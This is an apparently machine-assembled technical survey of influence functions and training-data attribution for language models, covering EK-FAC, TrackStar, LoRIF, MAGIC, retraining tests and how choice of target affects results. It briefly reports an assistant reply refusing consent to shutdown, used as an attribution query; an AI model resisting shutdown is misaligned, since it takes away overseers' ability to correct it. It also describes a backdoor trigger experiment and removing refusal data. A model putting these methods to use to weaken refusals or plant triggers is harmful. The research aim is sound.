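Before 2023, the largest models researchers had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They measured influence on the log-likelihood of a chosen reply. To reduce computation, they calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. In the two-parameter example, this rule gives damping of 0.21 and scores of 0.47 for A and 1.08 for B. B still ranks first, but its score is now just over twice A's instead of four times.

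With EK-FAC, the curvature calculation takes little compute, but Grosse and colleagues still needed a gradient for every training text they wanted to score. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat the work for each query. They tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is fast but misses any text that influenced the reply without sharing its wording. The second was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, then compare each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. With this method they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the corpus.

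One query was a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the highest-scoring passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks why the crew must leave it behind. Another high-scoring passage described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues computed these scores for pretrained models smaller than the assistant that wrote the reply, so the passages help explain how a pretrained model could come to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

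Grosse and colleagues scaled their scores so that a value of 1 meant that adding one copy of a passage to the training data would raise the reply's log-likelihood by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage exceeded 1 in the eight queries they plotted, so no single passage explained a reply. Still, in the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

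Passages whose high influence scores came from only a few tokens often looked irrelevant. Grosse and colleagues could not tell whether these scores reflected a real effect or an error in the approximation, and they left the most extreme cases out of their main examples.

### Storing compressed gradients

An auditor who expects to run many queries would prefer to compute the training gradients once and store them. Storing them at full size is impractical because a single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Random projection compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. On average, this preserves the dot products between gradients that the score requires, but it adds noise to each one, and the noise grows as the gradients are compressed further.

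The random matrix can itself be too large. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 compressed dimensions, it would occupy 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, instead uses two small random matrices for each layer, one to compress the layer's inputs and one to compress its output gradients. These matrices take up about one gigabyte. The software then multiplies the compressed inputs and gradients together, so it never has to form the full gradient.

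Choe and colleagues compared LoGRA with EK-FAC using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a billion tokens of web text. They estimated that EK-FAC would need 11,300 processor hours to score the texts for 256 queries. At its measured speed, LoGRA would need about 59 hours to build its index on one processor and less than two hours to score the texts for the same queries. The index occupied 3.5 terabytes. In smaller experiments with retrained models, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

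In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied projection to an entire pretraining corpus. They used their method, TrackStar, to score all 365 million passages that a model with 8 billion parameters had seen in training. They first divided each part of the gradient by its typical size, using averages that the training software had already recorded. They then projected the result to 65,536 numbers per passage, which took up 87 terabytes in total. Accuracy was still rising at that size, but they didn't have enough memory to store more numbers per passage.

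TrackStar computes its curvature matrix partly from the training passages and partly from the queries. Including the queries reduces the weight of whatever they all have in common. If an auditor asks 44 questions in the same chat format, TrackStar is then less likely to return passages that merely share the format. But a passage's score for one question also comes to depend on which other questions the auditor asks.

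### Normalising the scores

A few training texts can appear near the top for almost every query because their gradients are very large. This often happens with long or repetitive texts, since their gradients add up over many tokens. Choe and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each influence score by a measure of the training text's influence on its own loss. TrackStar uses a closely related method. It scales the corrected gradients of both the training text and the query to length 1, which makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1.

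In the two-parameter example, plain gradients give A and B the same cosine, 0.71, because normalisation removes the effect of A's larger gradient. If the curvature correction is applied to the gradients first, the cosines are 0.24 for A and 0.97 for B.

Normalisation discards the size of the effect. Suppose a third example, C, has a gradient that points in the same direction as B's but is a tenth as long. Its influence score is 0.2 instead of 2, but its cosine is also 0.97. A cosine can rank examples, but dividing it by $-n$ does not predict the effect of removing one.

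Normalisation can still improve the ranking. Chang and colleagues trained their model for one extra step on each of the ten highest-scoring passages for a query, and measured how much the probability of the queried answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 percentage points without normalisation and 1.95 with it. This is surprising, because passages with large gradients ought to change the model more. They conclude that normalisation removes noise from the scores. However, the test measures the effect of one extra training step, which is not the same as the effect of leaving the passage out from the beginning.

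### Current tools

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the stored gradients further. A projected gradient for one layer might be a 32 by 32 table of 1,024 numbers, which LoRIF approximates by one column multiplied by one row, or 64 numbers. It also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature and treats the rest as having no curvature except the damping. These savings allow a larger projection in the same space, and Li and colleagues found that this improved accuracy more than storing each gradient exactly.

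The comparison of methods used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, retrained on subsets of its data. Each subset's score is the sum of the scores of its examples. The correlation measures how well these sums rank the outputs of the retrained models, and 1 would be perfect. The times are for a batch of 487 queries and exclude building any index.

| Method | Rank correlation | Storage (GiB) | Time |
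|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, large index | 0.31 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, large index | 0.26 | 575 | 241 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium index | 0.21 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 575 | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate method in this comparison and needs the least storage, but it is slow because it recalculates the training gradients. Gradient similarity uses as much storage as LoGRA and takes just as long, yet its scores barely predict the results of retraining. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The index took up 334 GiB, and 1,000 queries ran in under four minutes.

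Some recent work still leaves out curvature. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) simplified LoRIF to plain gradient similarity and used only the last four blocks of the network. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They dropped the curvature correction because they only needed to rank examples for removal, not to predict the size of each effect. But the two-parameter example shows that ignoring curvature can change the ranking, so this shortcut needs support from experiments on the task at hand.

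*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that includes EK-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity. On one machine with eight A100 processors, the library could calculate gradient similarity for a model with 72 billion parameters, but EK-FAC only for models with up to 14 billion. It can also build a target from replies that a judge has graded.

Bergson also includes MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of a training run instead of relying on the curvature at its end. When Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared the scores with 400 retrained models, MAGIC reached a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. EK-FAC reached 0.39 in Li and colleagues' comparison, so figures from different training setups should not be ranked together.

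Quirke and colleagues then used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters to find the individual tokens from which it had learned hazardous biology. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. MAGIC must repeat the training run and save intermediate states. The company that fine-tuned the car assistant could do this, but an outside auditor who received only the training data and the final parameters would need a method such as EK-FAC or TrackStar.

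## Do the scores predict what happens when the model is trained again?

A retraining test checks an influence score's prediction by removing the example, training the model again and measuring the target. For logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum, the predicted and measured changes nearly match, but the predictions are much less accurate for neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested five networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they removed 20 training images one at a time, retraining from the original starting values each time. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is no better than guessing.

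Koh and Liang got their correlation of 0.86 from a more favourable test, in which they used only the images with the largest predicted effects and continued training from the finished model.

### Where neural networks depart from the derivation

The formula for the score assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it exactly. Developers often stop earlier, and Zhu and Cangelosi explain that this is one reason the calculation needs damping. Grosse and colleagues point out that if the Hessian has flat directions, the minimum's movement is not uniquely determined.

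The effect of removing a training example can depend on where retraining starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, and training example A requires $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$ while example B requires $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 2$. Training on both gives the parameters (2, 0). If the developer removes B and continues training from there, the parameters don't change, because they already fit A perfectly. But if the developer starts again from (0, 0) and trains on A alone, gradient descent ends at (1, 1), and the model's answer to B's input falls from 2 to 0. B's influence score is zero, because the fitted model has no error on B and so B's gradient is zero. That score correctly predicts the first result but not the second. Language models don't fit their training texts this perfectly, but they too can reach different parameters from different starting points.

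Training runs also differ because of their random starting values and data order, so some of the change a developer measures after a single retraining is unrelated to the removed example.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between a score and the result of retraining into five parts. Three arise because the score estimates a different change from the one full retraining produces. The score describes a change that starts from the trained parameters, whereas full retraining starts from scratch. Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The score also leaves out the further progress that an unfinished model would make if training continued. The other two parts are errors in the calculation, which come from using a linear approximation and inverting the Hessian imprecisely. In most of the neural networks they tested, these errors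 were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the score does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, changes the weight of one example $z$ by $\varepsilon$, and lets the parameters adjust. Two penalties restrain the adjustment, one for changing the model's outputs on the training data and one for moving the parameters:

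$$\theta_z(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, h_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$, $\lambda$ is the damping, and removal corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The Bregman divergence $B_i$ measures how far a new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output, then

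$$B_i(y, y^s) = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

For the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, this simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$, and the correct answer $t$ drops out. For a language model, the penalty amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The trained model already matches its own predictions, so it exactly minimizes this new objective when $\varepsilon = 0$, even if the original training stopped early.

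Suppose someone fits a single number to the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by gradient descent and stops at 3, before reaching the mean of 4. Removing the 10 and continuing to the new minimum gives 2.5, a change of only −0.5. This change combines the effect of removing the 10, which lowers the result, with the effect of finishing the training, which raises it. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives 1.25, a change of −1.75, and the influence function predicts a change of −1.4. With damping of 1, the changes are −0.78 for the PBRF and −0.70 for the influence function.

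The table gives the rank correlations between influence estimates and three ways of measuring the effect of a removal on the digit classifiers.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

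With only 20 removals per network, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction, but the PBRF's advantage is too large and consistent to be an accident. In a small language model with two transformer layers, unfinished training was the largest source of disagreement between the influence scores and retraining.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. Their argument holds when an auditor only needs a list of examples to read, but it is weaker when a company wants to know whether deleting data will repair its model. For the car assistant, the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it fitted the paint-stripper conversation slightly less well while keeping its other answers nearly the same.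 An assistant trained without that conversation might turn out differently, because its later training might have taken a different course.

### Retraining produces a distribution of models

Bae and colleagues' comparison treats the retrained model as a single object. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example shifts that distribution. If $\mu_D$ is the distribution of the target $f$ over training runs on the dataset $D$, the distributional influence of $z$ is

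$$\Delta\big(\mu_D,\; \mu_{D\setminus\{z\}}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice can change which example ranks highest. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A similar effect could matter for a harmful behaviour. An assistant's average rate of dangerous advice is 10% if every training run produces an assistant that gives it 10% of the time, or if nine runs in ten produce a safe assistant and the tenth produces one that always gives it.

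On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining can result from noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy". Suppose the log-likelihood of the jack reply varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one document lowers its average by 0.001. For the measured difference to be twice its standard error, an auditor would need 80,000 independent runs with the document and 80,000 without it. A method could predict the shift perfectly and still appear to fail in any test with a practical number of runs.

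They also prove a link between influence functions and real training. Unrolled differentiation follows a training run step by step to calculate how the final parameters would respond to a change in one example's weight. If the step sizes shrink suitably and the run settles into a local minimum, this response converges to the influence function plus a component along the flat directions, which the formula misses. The proof allows the loss to have many minima, but it requires other conditions, including that the example's own loss has no slope along the flat directions. On a small regression task, the results of the two calculations reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training.

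This result justifies influence functions better than the single-bowl derivation does, but it applies only to long training runs. Developers often fine-tune a language model with a single pass through the data, which may be far too short for the result to apply.

### Joint effects and redundancy

Companies usually delete several documents at once. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which can be wrong even when training involves no randomness. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10 is 5. Removing one 10 lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. The influence function predicts a change of −0.83 for each 10, or −1.67 for the pair. Even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only −2.0, because the second 10 makes up a larger share of the data once the first is gone.

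*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examined the removal of large groups of related examples. The errors could be large, although the predictions could still be useful. A single step of Newton's method described the actual effects surprisingly well. For a group $S$, it changes the parameters by

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(H - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

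Unlike the influence function, this step subtracts the group's curvature from the Hessian. For the six measurements, the curvature falls from 1 to 2/3, and −1.67 divided by 2/3 is exactly −2.5. The size of the influence function's error therefore depends on how much of the relevant curvature the group supplies. The error could be large even for forty-one copies of a forum post, which are a negligible part of a training corpus but may supply most of what the model learns about working under a jack.

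Suppose, as an extreme case, that the assistant gives the dangerous advice whenever at least one of the 41 copies is in its training data. Removing any single copy then changes nothing, so the 41 leave-one-out effects add up to zero, although removing all the copies would end the behaviour. The same problem occurs in regression, where outliers can mask one another. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this redundancy as common: related examples generally influence a prediction as a group, and their total effect is much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

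A smoother version of the example shows how large the error from summing individual effects can be. Suppose the strength of the habit is $k/(k+1)$ when the data contain $k$ copies. With 41 copies the strength is 0.976, and removing one lowers it by 0.00058. Summing that effect over all 41 copies gives 0.024, about a fortieth of the true drop from removing them all. When a developer adds copies, summing overestimates the effect. The first copy raises the strength by 0.5, so the sum predicts an increase of 20.5 for 41 copies, while the true increase is 0.976.

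Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples. Let $d = \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in S} H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ be the change in the parameters that the influence function predicts when the group is removed, and let $C$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the target. Their estimate of the effect of removal is

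$$d^\top \nabla f(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top C\,d.$$

The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second includes a contribution from every pair in the group and grows when the group's members affect the target in similar ways. Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and small model, using groups of similar examples because these are hardest to predict. The estimate had a higher rank correlation with actual retraining than the plain sum in all six cases, by up to 0.67. However, the correction accounts only for the curvature of the target. For the six measurements, the target is the mean, which has no curvature, so the estimate would remain −1.67.

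Redundancy also causes problems when scores are used to select training data. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so the top of a ranking may contain many examples that teach the model the same thing. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples chosen from about 270,000. Choosing the examples with the best individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19% with the top-scoring examples and 47% with random ones. Subtracting the overlap between examples raised the average across tasks to 66.9.

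A group's total score can also hide large differences between its members' scores. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out that a total near zero can come from examples with no effect or from strong effects that cancel. They measure the variation within a group as half the variance of its members' scores. Scores of 3 and −3 add up to zero, just as 0 and 0 do, but their variation is 4.5 instead of zero. Groups with more variation tended to have larger prediction errors. Choi and colleagues used the PBRF as their reference, so their improved estimates may not predict full retraining any better.

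### The linear datamodeling score

Because the effect of a single removal is so hard to measure, researchers usually test attribution methods on larger random removals. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate it, they draw many random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, they train a model without it and record the target. They also predict the target from the influence scores:

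$$\hat f(D\setminus S_j) = f(\theta(D)) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in S_j} I_f(z).$$

The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ results, usually averaged over many queries. The rank correlations in the earlier comparison of LoRIF, EK-FAC and other methods measure the same thing.

Randomness in training limits how high the score can go. If it causes as much variation in the results as the choice of data does, even a perfect prediction of the average result has an ordinary correlation of only 0.71 with the results of single runs. Averaging twelve runs for each subset of the data would raise this limit to 0.96.

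A method can also have a high LDS when its predictions are the wrong size. If it predicts changes of −3, −1 and 2 where retraining gives −30, −10 and 20, its LDS is 1. The random subsets also differ from the removals an auditor would make. Removing a random 1% of the data would remove, on average, less than one of the 41 copies of the forum post. The test would almost never measure the effect of removing all 41, so a method could score well without accounting for their redundancy.

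### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that predictions can match retraining almost perfectly under controlled conditions. They fixed the model's starting values, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so the same data always gave the same model and chance no longer limited the correlation between predicted and actual results. They then asked how this particular training run would have ended with different data, which they call single-model attribution.

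MAGIC calculates the derivative of the target with respect to every example's weight through the whole training run. It starts with the gradient of the target at the final parameters and works backwards. At each training step, it reloads the saved state and the batch, calculates how each example's weight affected the target through that step, and then calculates how sensitive the target was to the state before the step. Adding up each example's contributions from all the steps gives the exact influence function of the run, without inverting a Hessian or assuming that training reached a minimum.

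When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of 1% of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97 after instruction tuning, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. Its accuracy declined when the removals grew to 20% of the data, because the true effect departs from its linear prediction.

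For small random removals, a sum of individual effects can predict the result of retraining very well if those effects are right. EK-FAC's poor scores in this test must therefore come largely from how it estimates them. The comparison is harsh on EK-FAC, though, because it requires predictions for one particular run, and a method that does badly at this could still predict the average over many runs reasonably well.

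Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on the image classifier took 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. But EK-FAC's total computation stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. Scoring 440 replies from the car assistant separately with MAGIC would take the equivalent of 1,320 to 2,200 training runs.

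Averaging the replies into one target avoids most of this computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of queries. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate each query's scores from them. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, these estimates were more accurate than those from existing methods with the same number of passes.

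MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a tiny change in an example's weight must not change the result wildly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Developers can often find a smooth variant. They can also train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores don't cover the data from those steps. If a company trained its assistant with an unsuitable procedure, an auditor would have to analyse a modified version of the run instead of the one that produced the deployed model.

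### Deleting, doubling and rewriting the same examples

An LDS test measures the loss on fixed texts after training examples are removed at random. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used the scores to choose examples, changed them and checked whether the model behaved differently, which is what an auditor would want to do. Most of their experiments concerned abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

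The researchers fine-tuned four models with between one and seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples of instructions and replies. The target function was the average log-likelihood of 300 replies that declined to answer. They scored the examples with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, each 2.5% of the data. In one high-scoring example, the reply declined a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland because she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the reply confidently compared two musical works in response to a question about whether they were similar.

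Luo and colleagues then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the replies with stock refusals or agreements to help, such as "I am fully ready to comply with your request". They retrained each model from the same base model, with the examples in the same order, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison. They used another language model to judge how often the retrained models refused to answer.

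According to the scores, deleting the top examples should make a model abstain less often, and deleting the bottom examples should make it abstain more often. Doubling their weight should do the opposite. None of this happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, were not consistently larger than those of random changes, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights did not help, and neither did changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600. In several cases, a larger change moved the model further in the wrong direction.

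Rewriting the replies worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on replies that declined to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
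| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The models abstained less when the replies were replaced with ones that agreed to help. In both directions, the effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The models also declined some questions that they should have answered. For OLMo2-1B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 66% to 62–63%.

Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, which is evidence in favour of the scores. The rise in refusals alone is weaker evidence, because 1,600 new refusals would be expected to make a model refuse more often. The selected examples might merely have been questions that look unanswerable. To test this simpler explanation, Luo and colleagues also selected examples by how strongly the model's internal activity indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the replies to agree to help had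 a similar effect on both selections, but rewriting them to decline worked much better on the examples chosen by influence. In tests on OLMo2-1B, influence scores also outperformed gradient similarity and several other selection methods.

The same contrast appeared when OLMo2-7B learned to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test of such refusals, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting either the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal or those that supposedly weakened it lowered the score to 0.825. Rewriting the supposedly strengthening examples as agreement lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.631. Rewriting the supposedly strengthening examples as refusals raised the score only to 0.859. It also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, which lowered its score on XSTest, a test of this problem, from 0.516 to 0.252.

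Rewriting an example changes its gradient, so it does not test an influence function's prediction, which is about the effect of changing the original example's weight. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking as refusals increased abstention in all four models. The scores therefore seem to identify examples where a different reply would matter, but not to show reliably whether the existing reply encouraged or discouraged abstention.

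### What the failed removals refute

Luo and colleagues' results are evidence against deleting the examples with the most extreme EK-FAC scores and expecting the behaviour to change as predicted. They do not refute influence functions in general, since MAGIC's exact derivatives predicted the effects of small random removals almost perfectly. They also don't show that the model learned nothing from the deleted examples, because it may have learned much the same thing from the other 62,400.

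Luo and colleagues cite an earlier negative result from July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser and Lee studied broad habits that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 fine-tuning examples for each habit with several attribution methods, including EK-FAC. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining generally reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the main exception.

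A further experiment by Rosser and Lee suggests why. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, many of the same habits appeared. If almost any part of the data can produce a habit, no small set of examples is responsible for it, so even a perfect attribution method could not find one to delete. They suspect that the model had already learned these habits from assistant-like text earlier in training, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. If so, ranking the fine-tuning data would miss their source. The same kind of filtering did reduce harmful behaviour when the training data combined ordinary conversations with risky financial advice, so it does not fail on every kind of training data.

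The choice of target may also explain part of the failure. Luo and colleagues calculated their scores for the log-likelihood of 300 fixed replies, but judged the retrained models by the replies those models generated. Deleting training examples could have changed the log-likelihood as predicted without changing how the generated replies were judged.

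## When does a change in loss fail to track the behaviour of concern?

Luo and colleagues used 300 stock replies as targets. One of them responds to a question about when artificial intelligence will take over the world by saying that there is too little information for a reliable answer. A model that answered "Nobody knows" would also be abstaining, but in different words. Deleting training data could therefore make a model abstain more often and still make the 300 stock replies less likely.

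### One reply among many

The probability of a particular harmful reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of two factors:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = c \times w.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the model complies with the harmful request, and $w$ is the chance that a complying reply has exactly this wording. The loss on the reply is $-\log c - \log w$, so it changes when either factor changes.

Suppose a model complies with a request 90% of the time. Removing training example A makes one wording much rarer, so $w$ falls to about 14% of its former value, but the model still complies just as often. Removing example B leaves $w$ unchanged and cuts the chance of complying from 90% to 50%.

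| Example removed | Rise in loss | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| A | 2.0 | 90% |
| B | 0.59 | 50% |

B changes the loss by only $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, so a ranking by loss puts A first, even though removing A leaves the model as dangerous as before. A more accurate attribution method would not help, because the problem is the choice of target. Even MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, would give A the higher score.

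The logarithm makes the problem worse. Cutting the chance of complying from 90% to 9% would nearly end the behaviour but would raise the loss by only 2.3, barely more than A's change of wording did.

An auditor can reduce this problem by averaging over many harmful replies that the model itself wrote. A model that uses one wording less often must use others more often, so over a fair sample the small changes in $\log w$ average to zero and only the change in $\log c$ remains. With replies from a benchmark, the changes in $\log w$ don't necessarily average to zero, because the model may seldom write anything like those replies.

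Using the model's own replies as the target also has drawbacks. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that the methods were much worse at detecting unsafe training examples when the target was built from a small model's most unsafe replies than when it was built from labelled validation data. Different models also answer the same prompt differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

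### Tokens about style and topic

Most tokens in a harmful reply are harmless on their own. If the car assistant writes "Yes, you can safely work under the car with only a hydraulic jack, as long as the ground is level", nearly all the words restate the question or belong to ordinary English. The danger comes from a few, such as "yes", "safely" and "only". Training on a car manual could raise the reply's log-likelihood by making "hydraulic jack" more probable, regardless of the manual's safety advice.

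*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) reports how much individual tokens helped to find unsafe training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. Words such as "poison" and "weapon" helped a lot, while "and", "the" and "on" were useless. The gradient of a whole reply sums over all its tokens, so the harmless ones add noise.

A controlled experiment shows how much the choice of tokens can change the result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions, each with an explanation followed by the letter of the correct answer. They corrupted 500 examples by changing only the letter. In one of these, the letter for "two feet" follows a correct explanation that a car key is about two inches long. In another 500 examples, they kept the correct letter but replaced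 the explanation with one from a different question.

They then tried to find each kind of corruption with four attribution methods and several targets. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one in this experiment. The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong letters when the target used only the answer letter, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when it used only the loss on the explanation. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the explanation loss and 0.24 with a target based on the letter.

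The loss on the whole reply worked better for finding bad explanations than for finding wrong answer letters. Li and colleagues suggest that averaging the loss over all tokens dilutes the effect of the one letter that determines the answer.

The choice of target also affected behaviour after retraining. In a backdoor experiment with the same model, a trigger made the model choose a wrong answer 81% of the time. Li and colleagues then retrained the model without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest. The attack's success rate fell to 5% when the target was the answer letter, but only to 56% on average when the target was the loss on the whole reply. These experiments suit a narrow target unusually well because a single letter shows whether the model has misbehaved, which is not the case for behaviour such as giving dangerous advice about cars.

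### Probabilities and choices

A change in probability may not alter what the model does, because many applications make the model write its most probable token at each step. If the probability of opening with "Yes" falls from 95% to 60%, the loss on that token rises by 0.46, but the model still writes "Yes". If the probability falls from 51% to 49% and "No" has the remaining probability, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the model writes "No" instead.

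When the model instead draws tokens at random, its behaviour changes more smoothly. Li and colleagues prove that if one quantity always rises with another, ranking training examples by their exact effects on either gives the same order. For a single prompt with a one-word answer, an auditor can therefore rank examples by their effects on the log-likelihood instead of the probability. The result doesn't cover whole replies, because a model with a higher loss on the queried reply can comply more often, as A and B show.

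A change in loss can also fail to track the behaviour when both are averaged over several prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice 50% of the time for one prompt and 0.01% of the time for another. Removing training example C halves the larger rate, while removing example D cuts the smaller rate to a tenth. Removing D changes the average log-likelihood more than three times as much as removing C, because the change in log-likelihood depends only on the ratio between the old and new rates. But removing C lowers the average behaviour rate by 12.5 percentage points, while removing D lowers it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

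Even when researchers calculate every effect exactly, ranking training examples by their effect on loss can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on another measure. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression to classify pictures of clothing and measured how one further training step on each of 1,000 images would change its output. They compared the resulting rankings of the images using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by loss had a $\tau$ of 0.75 with the ranking by margin, which is the correct class's lead over its strongest competitor. The margin's sign determines whether the classifier's answer is correct. The ranking by loss had a $\tau$ of only 0.41 with the ranking by logit, the correct class's raw score before conversion to a probability.

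### Supplied text and generated text

The loss on a reply depends on the probability the model assigns to each token, given the reply's earlier tokens. In deployment, the model continues from tokens it generated itself, so it may never reach most of the contexts used to calculate that loss.

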